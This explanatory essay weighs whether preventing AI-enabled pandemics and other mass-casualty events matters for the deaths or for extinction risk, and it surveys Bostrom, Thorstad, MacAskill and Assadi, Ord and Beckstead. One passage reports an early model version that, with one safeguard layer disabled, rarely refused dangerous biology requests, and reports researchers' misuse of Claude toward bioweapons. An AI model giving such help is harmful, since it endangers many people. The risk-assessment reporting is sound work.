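# Preventing Mass-Casualty Events for the Sake of Extinction Risk: The Argument and the Objections

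## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause disasters that kill very large numbers of people without wiping out humanity. Nearly everyone who writes about AI risk wants to prevent such disasters, but they disagree about why. Some writers on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects, argue that preventing a disaster that would kill thousands or millions deserves priority because it could make human extinction more likely. Their critics reply that the deaths are reason enough, and that it is a mistake to treat the deaths as secondary.

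An everyday case suggests that the reason for preventing a disaster matters even when both sides would prevent it. Two nurses wash their hands before treating a patient, one because an infection could kill him and the other because an outbreak could close the only hospital in the region. On most days they behave alike, but if a patient's infection could not spread, only the first nurse would still have her reason to wash. The patient might also care which nurse treats him, even when both have washed their hands.

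### The basic terms

A *mass-casualty event* is a disaster that kills many people, from dozens to hundreds of millions, but that humanity survives. The Black Death is near the top of that range. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts its toll at 200 million, or four billion when scaled to today's population. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which the paper also describes, is at the very bottom. Members of a religious cult released a poisonous vapour on several trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800.

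Other writers draw the line elsewhere, and "catastrophic" means different things in different papers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies it to harm on the scale of several million deaths or to severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risk as a part of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it only for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, and that allow eventual recovery. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic in Chin's sense, but it would be catastrophic in the other sense only if it affected hundreds of millions more.

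An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three outcomes. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild an adequate civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have permanently lost any real influence over civilization's future. *Existential risk* is the risk of any of these, so it is broader than extinction risk.

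The number of dead therefore does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if some people survived, and that a large, healthy population could lose control of its future without any disaster.

Something has *instrumental value* if it is valuable because of what it brings about, and *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake. A bus ticket has only instrumental value, while a friendship has final value and may also have instrumental value. Preventing a pandemic is always a means to something, and the two sides disagree about whether the reason for doing it is ultimately the people who would otherwise have died or the survival of humanity.

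*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000 has an expected cost of £100. Someone who goes strictly by expected value would pay £50 to remove that risk, but not £500.

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Engineers act on a modest version of this view when they bury nuclear waste so that it will not poison people thousands of years from now. Strong longtermism holds that these effects usually matter most, mainly because future people could vastly outnumber those alive today.

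### The escalation argument

The argument at the centre of the dispute has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could cause, or help people to cause, a mass-casualty event.
2. Such an event would raise the probability of an existential catastrophe.
3. An existential catastrophe would be far worse than anything else that could happen.
4. So preventing the mass-casualty event has great value.

This is the *escalation argument*. Ord calls anything that plays the role described in premise 2 an *existential risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

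Empirically, the argument depends mostly on Premise 2. Hendrycks and colleagues state a version of it in one sentence, saying that severe malicious use of AI could destabilize society and so make other risks more likely. This is plausible, but in that sentence they don't estimate how much more likely those risks would become or explain by what route.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to existential catastrophe into stages. A dangerous process involving AI has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilization-scale catastrophe follows. The outcome becomes existential only if humanity then also fails to preserve or recover what it needs. They insist that each of these transitions needs its own argument, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. An event well below civilization scale would have to go through even more transitions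 to become existential.

The escalation argument works only if "raise" in premise 2 means that the pandemic itself adds to the risk of extinction, not just that the risk is higher in worlds that suffer one. A house that has had one electrical fire may be more likely to have another because its wiring is bad, and putting out the first fire doesn't fix the wiring. Similarly, a world careless enough to suffer an AI-enabled pandemic may face a higher risk of extinction because it is careless, whether or not the pandemic happens. If so, preventing the pandemic would leave the risk of extinction unchanged.

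The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also relies on expected value. The rise in probability may be tiny, and the conclusion follows only if one multiplies it by the size of the loss and bases the decision on the product. Someone who distrusts this method when probabilities are very small and stakes are enormous could accept all three premises and still dispute the word "great" in the conclusion. Premise 3 does not strictly depend on longtermism, since extinction would kill everyone now alive, but longtermism greatly widens the gap between extinction and every other disaster.

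The victims are part of the reasoning only in premise 1, since a mass-casualty event by definition kills many people. From premise 2 onwards, only the event's effect on the probability of extinction matters. Suppose an AI system instead set off a war scare that killed nobody but left governments so hostile to one another that the risk of extinction rose by the same amount. Premises 2 and 3 would still hold, and they would support an equally strong conclusion.

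Anyone who accepts the escalation argument can consistently also argue, much more briefly, that the event would kill many people, that their deaths would be terrible in themselves, and that there is therefore strong reason to prevent it. This shorter argument rests on the event's *direct toll*, the deaths and suffering it causes apart from any later effects, and needs no premise about extinction. The dispute is over whether the escalation argument adds to the shorter one or, in practice, replaces it.

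### What an AI mass-casualty event could be

Writers on the subject most often discuss a pandemic that someone starts deliberately with the help of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions, perhaps billions, is proportional to the number of people with the skill and access to create one, and that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. The proportionality is rough, because most people with the skill have no wish to use it. But a few exceptions are enough for the argument to hold, and the cult behind the Tokyo attack was one.

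The other common example is an attack on computer systems that run essential services, such as electricity, water or hospitals. Its path to a very large death toll is less direct. People would die from long outages, so the toll would depend heavily on how quickly engineers restored service.

Chin distinguishes a risk's first-order effects from its second-order effects. He counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as first-order, since someone releases an agent and people die. His example of a second-order effect is the political instability that might follow if AI put large numbers of people out of work. In those terms, the direct toll of a pandemic is a first-order effect and escalation is a second-order one. Chin adds that writers on AI risk often neglect second-order effects, which is a reason to expect less evidence for premise 2 than for premise 1.

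In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they described. Developers' assessments of their own models have changed considerably since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes the safety tests and safeguards for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) that OpenAI rated both models "Critical", the top of its scale, for cybersecurity and "High", one level below, for biological and chemical capabilities.

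Outside testers broadly support these ratings, with qualifications. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs, but Mathur noted in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given the model a head start inside the network. Infobae reported that no model broke into a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular. The biosecurity organization SecureBio, in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found the model highly capable in biology but saw no "distinct step change" from earlier models. It also found that an early version, tested with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused one type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

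Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, explains both. The lower one, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns whether it can stand in for expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

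In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but complained that the company had not made clear what test result would have changed its decision. MCNAIR's critique likewise calls for independent risk assessments. Both complaints have force, since the developer that sells a model also judges how dangerous it is. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

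These ratings concern what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to do it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI cautioned in the documentation for a biology model it released in October that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

The public record of actual misuse is short. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A month later, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen.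 So the evidence for premise 1 is fairly good on capability but sparse on actual incidents, and it has no bearing on premise 2.

### An invented pandemic

An invented case makes it easier to compare the two reasons for prevention. Suppose someone uses an AI system to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people and raises the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a pandemic of that size would add to the risk of extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly decline to give a figure for the probability of extinction from AI.

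The pandemic directly kills 10 million people but ends without wiping out humanity. The added extinction risk comes from what happens afterwards, perhaps weakened governments or a war that would not otherwise have started.

The 0.1 percentage points are the difference between two probabilities over the same period, say the rest of this century. If the chance of extinction would have been 1% without the pandemic, it is 1.1% with it (the 1% is invented too). Writing E for extinction and C for the pandemic, the assumption is that

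P(E | C) − P(E | not C) = 0.001,

where P(E | C) is the probability of extinction given that the pandemic happens. The example also stipulates that the pandemic causes the whole difference, which rules out the bad-wiring explanation.

This difference is easily confused with the probability that a catastrophe and an existential outcome both occur, which Sienicki and Sienicki use. They calculate it by multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by P(E | C). As they say, this formula follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities and does not establish causation. In the example, P(E | C) is 1.1%, but 1 percentage point of that risk exists without the pandemic. Someone who assumed that preventing the pandemic removed all 1.1 points would overstate the effect of prevention on extinction risk elevenfold.

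The 0.1-point increase is also a net figure. A disaster can act as a *warning shot*, frightening governments into precautions against a worse one, and those precautions could offset some or all of the added danger. The example assumes that the chance of extinction is still 0.1 points higher after any such precautions. It leaves out irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, so the only two quantities to compare are the 10 million deaths and the 0.1-point increase in the chance of extinction.

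## The case for putting extinction first

Weighing 10 million deaths against a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction requires some idea of how bad extinction would be. Writers who put extinction first think it would be so much worse than any disaster humanity survives that a small change in its probability can outweigh millions of deaths. They accept that those deaths are terrible. They often introduce the comparison with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

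### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes the passage and builds on it.

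Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is much larger than the difference between that war and extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because of the people who would never be born. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors rebuilt, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead of them. Parfit compared that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

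The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If they never did, the war that killed 99% would be an existential catastrophe, and most of the loss would have happened before the last 80 million people died.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom put numbers on the loss. He made some simplifying assumptions: that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. He then supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years:

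1 billion people × 1 billion years = 10^18 years of life

10^18 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

That is ten thousand trillion lives. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8). Bostrom concluded that this reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

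He considered 10^16 conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including computer minds, his lower bound was 10^54 years of experience, but the smaller number is enough for his argument.

Almost all of the value comes from people who do not exist yet. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, the same reduction in risk would save 80 lives in expectation. Bostrom mentions other reasons to fear extinction that don't depend on this calculation. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and one might also think that each generation has a duty to pass on what it inherited. These ideas support taking extinction very seriously, but they don't show that reducing its probability by one hundred-millionth is worth a hundred million lives.

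Bostrom used this calculation to support a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. Even for them, he wrote, it is "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He saw it as a way to set priorities, since he thought altruism too scarce to use on projects that do much less good.

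### What happens to the direct toll

After the calculation, Bostrom made the point in the paper that matters most for mass-casualty events. One might argue, he wrote, that saving a billion lives would also change the total amount of existential risk, and that this indirect effect, "positive or negative", is almost certainly larger in absolute value than the direct benefit of saving those people.

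A billion lives are one ten-millionth of 10^16. So if a billion people's survival changed the probability of an existential catastrophe by more than 1 in 10 million, in either direction, that change would outweigh the billion lives. It is hard to believe that the survival of an eighth of humanity would make less difference than that. Someone who accepts the 10^16 figure and decides by expected value should probably accept that the effect on existential risk matters more than the billion lives.

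This reasoning already includes the escalation argument. Letting a billion people die could raise existential risk, and if it did, that would be the main reason to save them. In the hypothetical pandemic, an added extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points means an expected loss of 10 trillion lives (0.001 × 10^16). The direct toll is 10 million, a millionth of that. The sum includes these deaths, but their number could be ten times larger or smaller without affecting any decision. This is called *swamping*, where one consideration is so large that the others are counted but never change the result.

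Bostrom claimed that saving a billion people would affect existential risk, for better or worse, and that this effect would matter more than the lives saved. The possibility of a negative effect is awkward for the view, because if saving them raised existential risk, the same calculation would count against doing so. Bostrom did not recommend letting anyone die, and his reservation about other moral ends gives him grounds not to, but those grounds are not part of the calculation.

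Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom treats survivable disasters as competing with existential risks for attention. He worries that money for research on existential risk could shift towards global catastrophes that pose little or no threat to humanity's survival. In a note on how politicians might exploit public fear, he considers keeping the total amount of concern about risk constant, so that people who worry more about existential risk would worry less about "a few thousand people dying in the odd terrorist attack or natural disaster". He offers this only as a possible remedy for fear-mongering, but it shows how an extinction-first view can make smaller disasters seem less urgent when nobody has connected them to extinction.

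### "Mere ripples"

The idea goes back at least to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where he first stated maxipok. He listed some of the worst disasters on record, including both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He wrote that they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Critics have held the phrase against him. In the same paper he wrote that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a conventional world war would be "extremely horrible".

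He used the comparison to support the factual claim that none of these disasters had "significantly affected" the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined humanity's long-term fate. The claim about suffering is doubtful, unless "significantly" means "as a share of all the suffering there has ever been". The claim about humanity's fate is more plausible, since the population recovered each time.

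That record is also some evidence against the escalation argument. If the Black Death did not change humanity's long-term prospects, a pandemic that killed 10 million people might not either. Bostrom could reply that a disaster can shift the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 million without leaving a trace in the historical record. People also cannot look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so a record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The list also includes a possible counterexample, the Second World War. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because of the war, and Bostrom calls the first test of the bomb the first existential risk that humans created, because some feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere.

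Bostrom recommended monitoring epidemics, stockpiling antidotes and rehearsing quarantine, and noted that the same measures work against both engineered plagues and limited outbreaks. He thought that spending more of the defence budget on them would probably be worth the cost even without considering existential risk.

### Thorstad's objection: a risky future is a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of Bostrom's framework for the sake of argument, including expected value and the equal worth of future lives, but disputes his numbers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that 10^16 people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries in a row. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Bostrom himself says that estimates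 of 10–20% for this century are fairly typical. So even a tiny reduction in extinction risk over a billion years may require making each century about a hundred thousand times safer than this one, and nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the millionth century.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops the point with a simple model. Let every century of human life have the same value v, and let every century carry the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

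v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount f, while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged, is worth f × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. In this model, an equal cut in risk is worth less when the continuing risk is higher, because humanity would probably be wiped out later anyway, though people who warn that extinction is likely tend to think that makes prevention more valuable.

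Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe if she survives the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on getting through it. The other must survive a whole year to be safe. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

His formula changes the conclusion about the hypothetical pandemic. The table shows the expected loss from the 0.1 points of extinction risk it adds, under different assumptions. A century of human life here means eight billion lives of a hundred years each.

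| Assumption about the future | Expected lives lost through added extinction risk | Compared with the direct toll of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 million | 0.8 times |
| Future people count; risk stays at 20% per century | 40 million | 4 times |
| Future people count; risk stays at 1% per century | 800 million | 80 times |
| A billion people live for a billion years | 10 trillion | 1 million times |

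With a constant extinction risk of 20%, the escalation argument still gives the larger reason to prevent the pandemic, but the direct death toll is no longer negligible. If the pandemic added 0.01 percentage points to the risk instead of 0.1, the expected loss through extinction would be 4 million lives, which is less than the direct toll.

Thorstad also applies the point to spending on biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that reduced biological extinction risk by 1%. In one version of their model, it saved a year of life for $18 to $50. When Thorstad added the other threats to humanity, at a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. With a total risk of 1% per century, the original estimate hardly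 changes. As he presents it, the model counts only the future that extinction would destroy, so including the people the programme would save from pandemics that humanity survived could make the programme look better.

The main reply to Thorstad is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. By Thorstad's own figures, this would restore most of Bostrom's case. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the 20% risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

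Bostrom gives reasons to expect such a drop once humanity has mature technology. Self-sustaining colonies in space could outlive a disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous inventions would remain to be made, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. Thorstad answers that colonies mainly protect against natural dangers such as asteroids, since an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could plausibly reach nearby planets. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from natural dangers at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad also examines the hope that humanity will become wiser, which he finds short on detail. He then considers an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. In that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology.

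He explicitly sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk, so much of the disagreement remains open, especially for people who expect such AI soon. A defender of Bostrom also doesn't have to be sure of the hypothesis. Someone who gives the optimistic version a 10% chance, and ignores every other possibility, still gets an expected value of 16 centuries. But the less likely the hypothesis is, the more this reply depends on multiplying a small probability by a very large value.

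### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some philosophers reject that way of deciding because it lets tiny chances of an enormous gain determine every decision, which they call *fanaticism*. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or reduce existential risk by 1 in 100 million. By Bostrom's calculation it should choose the reduction, even though a million people would die and the choice would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

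The objection is much weaker against the hypothetical pandemic. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is small, but people wear seat belts to guard against smaller ones. The objection would matter more if the added risk were closer to 1 in a billion, the level at which the expected loss of lives, out of 10^16, equals the 10 million deaths. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, so a defender of the escalation argument needs some reason to think the real figure is nearer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a billion.

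Thorstad is critical of the astronomical numbers, but he doubts that worries about risk-taking alone would defeat them. He cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per life saved in expectation. It is difficult to reject such searches just because the lives are in the future and the chance of saving them is small. He thinks worries about risk-taking become more persuasive once the numbers have been corrected.

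Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. With a limit, for any given sacrifice, some probability is too small to justify it. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that what people should do today would then, strangely, depend on how well ancient societies or aliens have lived. If those other populations are very large, nothing anyone does now changes the total much, so the capped sum behaves almost like an uncapped one.

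### MacAskill and Assadi's correction

MacAskill and Assadi share Bostrom's concern for the long-term future but reject maxipok. They also reject the conclusion of his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and go strictly by expected value should make minimizing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In their view, people can also improve the future that humanity will have if it avoids catastrophe. They therefore split the value of an action x into two parts:

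(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which the person wastes the time or money. The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making a surviving civilization better.

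In one example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the baseline future is worth 100 units, eliminating the extinction risk gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit (the existential impact), while authoritarian rule loses 5 units (the trajectory impact). Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, which would leave the world 4 units worse off.

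Bostrom defends this priority by arguing that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If so, almost all that matters is which kind we get. He has suggested that civilizations that become good enough would tend to approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. They add that different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently, leaving the future anywhere between worthless and excellent.

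MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions in place permanently as it is to bring extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and a dictator who held power for only ten years might use that time to keep power until such AI arrived. This challenges the defense that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects because even world wars and dictatorships eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi are considerably uncertain about all this, but the possibility that they are wrong is not enough to support maxipok, which requires trajectory changes to be negligible. The example of the dictator makes that hard to believe.

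Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, makes clear that none of this reduces the importance of preventing extinction in absolute terms. But it does mean the invented pandemic could matter in another way. If frightened governments took emergency powers and never gave them up, the future could be worse even if the risk of extinction stayed the same. The escalation argument would then need a wider premise about the pandemic's effects on the whole long-term future.

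The change would add almost no weight to the deaths themselves. They belong in the trajectory impact, because a surviving world that had lost 10 million people would be worse than one that had not, but 10 million lives are only a billionth of Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to concentrate on grand challenges, which they define as events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On Bostrom's figure, that is 10 trillion lives. A disaster that killed seven billion people would reach less than a thousandth of that threshold if its later effects were left out.

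## The case for treating mass-casualty events as risk factors

Some writers who share MacAskill and Assadi's concern for the long-term future think survivable disasters have large enough later effects that preventing them should be a high priority. Toby Ord supplied terms for these effects and a way to measure them. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, made the case for preventing very large disasters in particular.

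### Ord's test

People who study existential risk usually sort it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggested dividing the same total differently. He defined the size of a feature of the world as a risk factor as the amount by which total existential risk would fall if humanity could remove that feature for the next hundred years.

Ord's main example is a war between great powers, like the two world wars. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he imagined a button that would make such a war impossible. He thought that pressing it would remove "something like a tenth" of the existential risk over the next century. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, a tenth is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than 150 times his estimate for all natural dangers together. In an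 interview with Andy Fitch, Ord pointed to the last century for support: the atomic bomb was developed during a great-power war, and friction between great powers then drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

The tenth is Ord's judgement, not the output of a model. In the book he asks readers to start from their own estimate of the total risk and consider how much of it would disappear. The button makes clear that he is making a causal claim, which the escalation argument needs, but it is less clear what the button removes. Ord expects the benefit to come from more international cooperation and less weapons-building, but a world could avoid war and still have hostile governments building weapons. If the button stops only the fighting, the fall in risk should be smaller than a tenth, because the underlying hostility would remain.

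Ord's measure also includes the chance that the event happens, whereas the extra 0.1 percentage points in the invented pandemic applied only if the pandemic happened. If the chance of such a pandemic this century were 10%, then ruling it out would lower existential risk by 0.01 points (10% of 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. For war, the calculation can be run in reverse. The 80,000 Hours profile *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. At a constant rate, that is about three in four over a century. Ord's 1.7 points would then mean that a war, if it came, would add a little over 2 points, assuming the whole effect came from war itself and none from preparing for it.

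The sizes of the risk factors in a long list could add up to more than the total existential risk, because their effects can overlap. Suppose that removing great-power war would lower existential risk by 1.7 points and that removing the race to build military AI would also lower it by 1.7 points. Removing both might lower it by only 2 points, because much of the danger in the race comes from the prospect of war.

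Ord called his own idea "a dangerous observation". People can claim that almost any good cause makes humanity a little safer, and he worried that they would relabel the work they already wanted to do as existential risk reduction. A generic cause might have a large total effect, but if millions of people already work on it, one more person will add little. The same applies to mass-casualty events: even if pandemics are a risk factor, a particular hospital programme may not be among the best ways to reduce existential risk.

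### Stress and double catastrophes

A disaster could raise extinction risk by leaving humanity too weak to survive a second one. Ord doubts that this adds much risk, because both disasters have to happen. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000.

He gave Wiblin and colleagues some trial numbers for climate change. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so extreme warming would add 9 in 10,000. Multiplied by the 1 in 20 chance of such warming, this adds about 1 in 22,000 to the risk of extinction.

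A milder effect on a bigger danger can add much more risk. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If ordinary climate change strains governments and the relations between them enough to make both risks a tenth higher than they would otherwise be, it contributes about 1.2 percentage points, well over two hundred times as much as the double catastrophe. Ord guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 points as a direct risk. He described these figures as very rough, and noted that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change much more dangerous than he did, largely because of its indirect effects.

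On this reasoning, a mass-casualty event would matter most for its effect on how humanity handles advanced AI and engineered pathogens. A pandemic that came nowhere near causing extinction could still have such an effect, for instance if rival governments blamed each other and stopped cooperating on safety.

Whether the 0.1 points in the invented case are plausible therefore depends on how high existential risk already was. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century needs to believe only that the pandemic raises the risk by 0.6% of its existing level. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has to believe that the pandemic doubles it. The second premise of the escalation argument is therefore easiest to accept for people who think the world is already very dangerous. Thorstad's objection is also strongest against them, unless they expect the danger to pass. Ord does expect this,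 and thinks the danger can last only a handful of centuries.

### Beckstead's "dual focus"

Beckstead's essay appeared in 2015 on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He was writing for people who already accept something close to maxipok, so he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the long-term potential of humanity is what counts. Many of them had concluded that they should work almost entirely on events that could kill everyone. Beckstead thought this did not follow, and that they should also try to prevent disasters that kill hundreds of millions. His argument has two premises:

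1. For almost every danger, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than one that kills everyone.
2. After such a disaster civilization would probably recover, but there is some chance that it would not.

A disaster's contribution to long-term risk is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that civilization never fully recovers from it. Beckstead guessed that the contribution from survivable disasters was "in the same rough ballpark" as the contribution from extinction events. He gave no figures, but as an invented example, if a disaster that kills hundreds of millions has a 5% chance of happening and a 2% chance of preventing full recovery, it contributes 0.1%, the same as an extinction event with a 0.1% chance of happening. The disaster in this example is 50 times as likely as the extinction event, so a 1 in 50 chance of no recovery makes their contributions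 equal. If it were 1,000 times as likely, a 1 in 1,000 chance would be enough.

The first premise is the less controversial one. An engineered pandemic that kills a large part of humanity is much easier to imagine than one that kills everyone. A nuclear war that severely disrupts civilization seems much more likely than one followed by a nuclear winter that leaves no survivors. Beckstead believed that most people who wanted to focus on extinction events would agree.

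He based the second premise mainly on our ignorance of why the last few centuries brought scientific, economic and social progress without parallel in earlier history. Scholars disagree about the causes. The historian David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialization, such as the eventual use of fossil fuels, were more or less bound to come once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr credited an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which he thought nobody would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture might end the progress too.

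Beckstead compared humanity to a sapling whose owner has little experience of saplings, does not know how they work, and wants it to become a great redwood. Even if she knew it would survive losing 40% of its branches, she could not be confident that it would grow as tall. The comparison conveys well why survival is not the same as full recovery. It also assumes that progress is delicate, although most trees recover from pruning. The owner could learn this from other saplings, but no one can check how other civilizations fared after losing hundreds of millions of people in an industrial age.

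Beckstead also suggested that a disaster might fall hardest on the few regions where most innovative science happens and kill the people who know how to do it. Much of that skill passes directly from teachers to students, so progress might stall for decades or longer. During the stall, some other catastrophe could strike with weapons that already existed, or an authoritarian regime could take hold and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Beckstead thought the danger of creating a superintelligent AI with the wrong values would be much greater if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. Ord considers such an AI the most likely cause of extinction.

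He briefly considered ways a disaster might improve the long-term outlook, such as by serving as a warning shot, and judged that the harmful effects were larger. He admitted that this judgement would be hard to justify formally.

#### How large a disaster?

The essay supports less than people who cite it for smaller disasters might hope, because Beckstead was writing about events that kill hundreds of millions. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, 3–5% of everyone alive, and the Second World War killed 40 to 85 million. Beckstead says events like these mostly did not endanger the progress of civilization, though he adds that the war could have ended worse. A pandemic that killed 10 million people today would kill about one person in 800. A loss that small would be very unlikely to stop civilization's progress.

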